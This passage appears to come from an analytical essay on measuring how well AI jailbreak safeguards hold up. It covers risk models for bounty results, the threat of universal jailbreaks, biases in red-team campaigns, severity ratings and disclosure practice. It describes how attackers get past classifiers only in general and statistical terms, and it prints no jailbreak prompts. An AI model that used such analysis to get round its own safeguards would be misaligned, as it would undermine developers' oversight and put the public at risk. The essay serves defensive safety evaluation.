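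where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect without the assistant.

Suppose 20 novices a year attempt something that requires 90 answers, at three a day, and anyone who gets all 90 has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If half the novices would persist that long, one a year succeeds on average. Now suppose the red team needs an extra day per request to get past the safeguards. The attempt then takes 120 days, and if only 5% would persist that long, the average falls to 0.1 a year. But if real attackers needed only an extra half a day per request, they would finish in 75 days. If 15% would persist that long, the average would be 0.3 a year,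 three times the developer's estimate from the red team's result.

Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Experts have to guess a, D and f(t), so the estimate would be uncertain even after a perfect red-team test. Still, a developer using the model has to state its assumptions about attackers. A developer can also argue that its defences meet a standard instead of giving a numerical estimate. Anthropic argued this in its safeguards report of the same month, using the standard in its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

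### When every step has to work

Sharma and colleagues use a simpler risk model to connect the results of their first bounty to real risk. In it, an attacker has to complete N steps in a row. An answer with as much detail as an unguarded language model's gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and one with half the detail gives a 50% chance. Their best tester got full detail on six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half.

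The chance of getting full detail at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The chance of success is higher, because half the detail is sometimes enough. The chance of succeeding at each step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, so the chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.77^10, or about 7%. With an unguarded model, it would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The model treats the steps as independent, so that getting past the safeguards at one step doesn't help with the next. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It fails completely once the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same method then works at nearly every step. The last column of this table shows what happens if an attacker has just a 1% chance of having one that restores the model's full ability:

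| Steps | Unguarded | Guarded, independent steps | Guarded, 1% chance of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 0.89% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 0.08% |

If the steps in a 50-step process are independent, the safeguards cut the average chance of success about 36,000-fold. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of 100,000-fold. But a 1% chance that the attacker has a universal jailbreak limits the reduction to about 100-fold. If that chance is u, the reduction can't exceed 1/u, however long the process is. Even if the bounty's 183 testers had been a random sample of attackers, their failure would have been consistent with a u as high as 1.6%, which limits the reduction to about 60-fold. The independence model can't support a claim about universal jailbreaks, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't have one.

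A universal jailbreak may also make the model less accurate. If it lowered the attacker's chance of success at each step from 95% to 80%, the chance of completing a 50-step process would fall from 7.7% to about 0.001%. The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured reduced accuracy substantially, but the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks that hardly reduced it.

The model in the safety case has a similar weakness. E(r) grows with every request when jailbreaks are narrow, but an attacker needs to obtain a universal jailbreak only once. In the earlier example, an attacker who finds one in four days finishes in 34 days instead of 120, and someone who copies one from a forum finishes in about 30.

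Clymer and colleagues deal with this by simulating what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. A developer that can respond within a month therefore has two months to notice the problem. This is a good argument when harms are slow, if the developer can detect a jailbreak within those two months. They leave harms that take only a few days as an open problem.

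### Which way the biases run

Some features of a bounty make it harsher on the defence than real attacks would be, and others make it milder. The last column summarises what Anthropic's classifier campaigns have measured:

| Feature of the test | Compared with real attacks | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on which answers passed | Harsher | No |
| Knowledge of the system's design | Harsher | No |
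| No account bans | Harsher | No, though Clymer and colleagues propose a method |
| Limited hours | Milder | Partly: successful attacks took 27 to 100 hours on average, and first-bounty testers averaged about 26 |
| Payout threshold | Milder | Partly: answers in the public challenge clustered at the pass mark |
| Screened cohort | Milder | Direction only: outside experts found universal jailbreaks after a bounty had found none |
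| Fixed questions | Milder | Partly: between 4 and more than 30 reports passed, depending on the question |

A developer that calls its test conservative is usually thinking of the features that make it harsher than real attacks. Those are the features that haven't been measured, so no one can tell whether they offset the ones that make the test milder.

Feedback and knowledge of the design mainly help someone find an attack, and a person who copies a published jailbreak needs neither. Once somebody has shared a universal jailbreak, most of the safety margin that seemed to come from withholding them is gone. Account bans can still stop people who copy the jailbreak.

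Developers could measure several of these effects by randomly assigning testers to different conditions. Clymer and colleagues describe three grading conditions. In the most realistic, testers don't know the right answer and are heavily penalised for each wrong submission. In another, they can submit repeatedly without penalty, and in the easiest, they see the right answer beforehand. If testers took 60 hours to break the defence with penalties and 20 hours without them, the developer could estimate that feedback makes an attack about three times faster.

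### Why held-out attacks aren't future attacks

Sharma and colleagues also tested how an improved pair of classifiers handled unfamiliar attacks. They took attacks from published methods, their own red-teaming and various ways of rewriting text, applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons, and kept those that worked on an unguarded model. The test included 5,681 held-out attempts, built from components that they hadn't used to vary the training data. Some were entirely new, and they had designed others specifically to get past classifiers. The guarded model blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for a model with refusal training alone.

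Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless found two classes of attack that got past classifiers of this generation. Testers also found four universal jailbreaks of Cunningham and colleagues' split system, a different build with the same basic design. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and trained the prompt classifier to block some attempts to disguise answers.

The 95% figure has some technical weaknesses. The researchers chose the classifiers' blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset while limiting false alarms, so the test wasn't fully independent of the tuning. The held-out attacks were unfamiliar mainly to the prompt classifier. The answer classifier did better on them than on the other attacks, perhaps because they tended to produce poor answers that looked suspicious.

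But even a flawless test of this kind would have had the same basic limitation. With 5,681 attempts, the sampling error on a figure of 95% is only about 0.6 percentage points, but that margin applies only to how well the classifiers handle more attacks assembled from the same stock of components. The attempts also recombine a much smaller number of ideas, so the test contains far fewer than 5,681 independent chances to discover a blind spot. Real attackers see what the defence blocks and look for something it misses, rather than choosing from the stock at random. Their attacks therefore depend on the defence, so a developer can't set aside a sample of them before building it.

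Splitting the data by date would be a better test. The developer would freeze a classifier, collect the attacks people devise against it over the next six months, and report the share it blocks each month. If the share fell from 95% to 80%, outsiders would have a rough idea of how quickly such results go out of date. The test would still cover only attacks people invented in those six months.

The same limitation applies to current public rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tests, among other things, whether models still refuse under "common adversarial techniques". This is useful for comparing models and for catching developers that haven't fixed old problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public competitions, which should keep them more up to date. In November it estimated a 1.4% chance that one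 attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a person with a new idea might do much better.

### How discovery effort enters a severity rating

Once somebody has found an attack, the developer has to decide how much it matters. A draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks from Anthropic, which SecurityBrief UK reported on 3 July 2026, runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Raters score an attack on four factors:

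- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many targets and kinds of task it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone with the technique needs to launch an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is zero whatever the other scores are.

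The effort of finding an attack affects the rating only through the discoverability score. A technique gets the full score if it is public or very easy to find, and zero if it took months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. If "or" applies, a jailbreak that a tester found in an afternoon and reported privately would score zero, even though someone else could find it the next afternoon and publish it. Separate scores for secrecy and for the hours testers needed would avoid this problem.

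The scale rates attacks that people have found, so it can't rate a defence that has survived a campaign. A rating can also change as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The rating would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would be zero, because every scanner detects it.

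In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system also considers scope and how easy the attack is to deploy. A common scale would make reports from different companies easier to compare, but it would not show what the testers missed.

### What would make the tests more informative

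No single group of testers resembles the attacker population, so a developer could combine bounty hunters, contractors, government experts and automated attackers, and report each group's effort and results separately. Adding the hours together would hide whether one group finds what another misses, which is the most useful comparison. Even a mixed cohort is not a random sample of attackers, and some skilled people will refuse to join on any terms the developer would accept.

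Paying red-teamers more for stronger attacks gives them less reason to stop early. Anthropic partly did this in its later bounties, and the bonus in the safety case goes further. The extra money will be wasted if the grader gives high scores to long answers that nobody could use, so the developer should have experts check the best submissions before tying more pay to the score.

Standing bounties give people time to develop difficult attacks and let the developer hear about techniques that appear after release. They work only if researchers expect a fair response. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, finds that companies dispute the severity of what it reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee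 that they will act. Public deadlines for a reply and a fix would probably attract more reports than a modest increase in the prize.

Fast patching limits how long people can use an attack after the developer learns of it. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier covers only the technique reported in June, and attackers will try variants. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of a jailbreak and giving each to a different tester, to measure how well patching works against variants. They also suggest running the patching process after a tester has fulfilled about three requests, if a real novice would benefit from no more than three a day. Otherwise a tester could use a new jailbreak to finish the whole list before the daily update.

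None of this measures how much a campaign misses. To estimate that, the developer could plant weaknesses in a test version and count how many the testers find, as software engineers have long done with bugs. Suppose the testers find seven of ten planted weaknesses and no others. If the system had one real weakness that was equally hard to find, there would be about a 30% chance that they had missed it. Someone who began with even odds that such a weakness existed would now put the probability at 23%. If the testers had found only two of the ten, the probability would be 44%. These figures are rough because, with just ten planted weaknesses, finding seven is consistent with a true detection rate from 35% to 93%.

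The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty had an implementation error that acted like a planted weakness, though it was accidental. One report exploited it, which is encouraging. But if each of the 183 active testers had a 1 in 183 chance of finding the error, a similar group would miss it 37% of the time. This is only an illustration, because others may have noticed the error without reporting it.

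Planted weaknesses have to be about as hard to find as real ones. If each takes five hours to find, finding all ten is little evidence that testers would find an attack that takes 100 hours. Old classifiers are a practical solution, because developers already know some of their weaknesses and how long testers needed to find them. A developer could give an old version to randomly chosen testers without telling them which version they have, and pay them normally for what they find. This looks like the most useful of these remedies for the effort, since it would show how strong the evidence from a clean result is and needs no new discoveries about attacks.

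### What a good claim should include

A result should also have an expiry date. A new model, classifier or product feature can invalidate it, and new techniques make it less reliable even if the developer changes nothing. If a technique that could beat a given design appeared once a year on average, the chance that none had appeared would be 78% after three months and 61% after six. Nobody knows the true rate, so any date is a judgement, but setting one at least commits the developer to testing again.

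FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is a good example of a specific claim, because it gives each model's result as a cost to the attacker. A claim from a human red-teaming campaign needs more detail, because so much depends on the people and their pay. With invented figures, it might read:

> Between 1 February and 30 April 2027, 140 people tried to jailbreak version 4 of our safeguards on Model X. The safeguards block 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The testers were 100 screened bounty participants, 30 contractors and 10 government experts. They knew how the classifiers worked, had unlimited queries and learned which answers passed. We did not ban accounts. We logged 4,500 hours of work, with a median of 20 hours per person, and 15 people worked for more than 100 hours. We paid up to $50,000 per attack. The reward rose with the detail of the answers, up to the level of an unguarded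 model, and contractors also received a wage. We counted an attack as universal if it got the model to answer at least eight of ten questions about biological weapons with 75% of an unguarded model's detail. Nobody found one, but the result is consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,500 hours of similar work. Four attacks got answers to between five and seven questions. We gave 50 other testers, picked at random from the same pool, a version with ten planted weaknesses, and they found seven of them. This result does not cover other subjects or techniques that appear after April. It expires on 31 October 2027, or as soon as we change the model or its safeguards.
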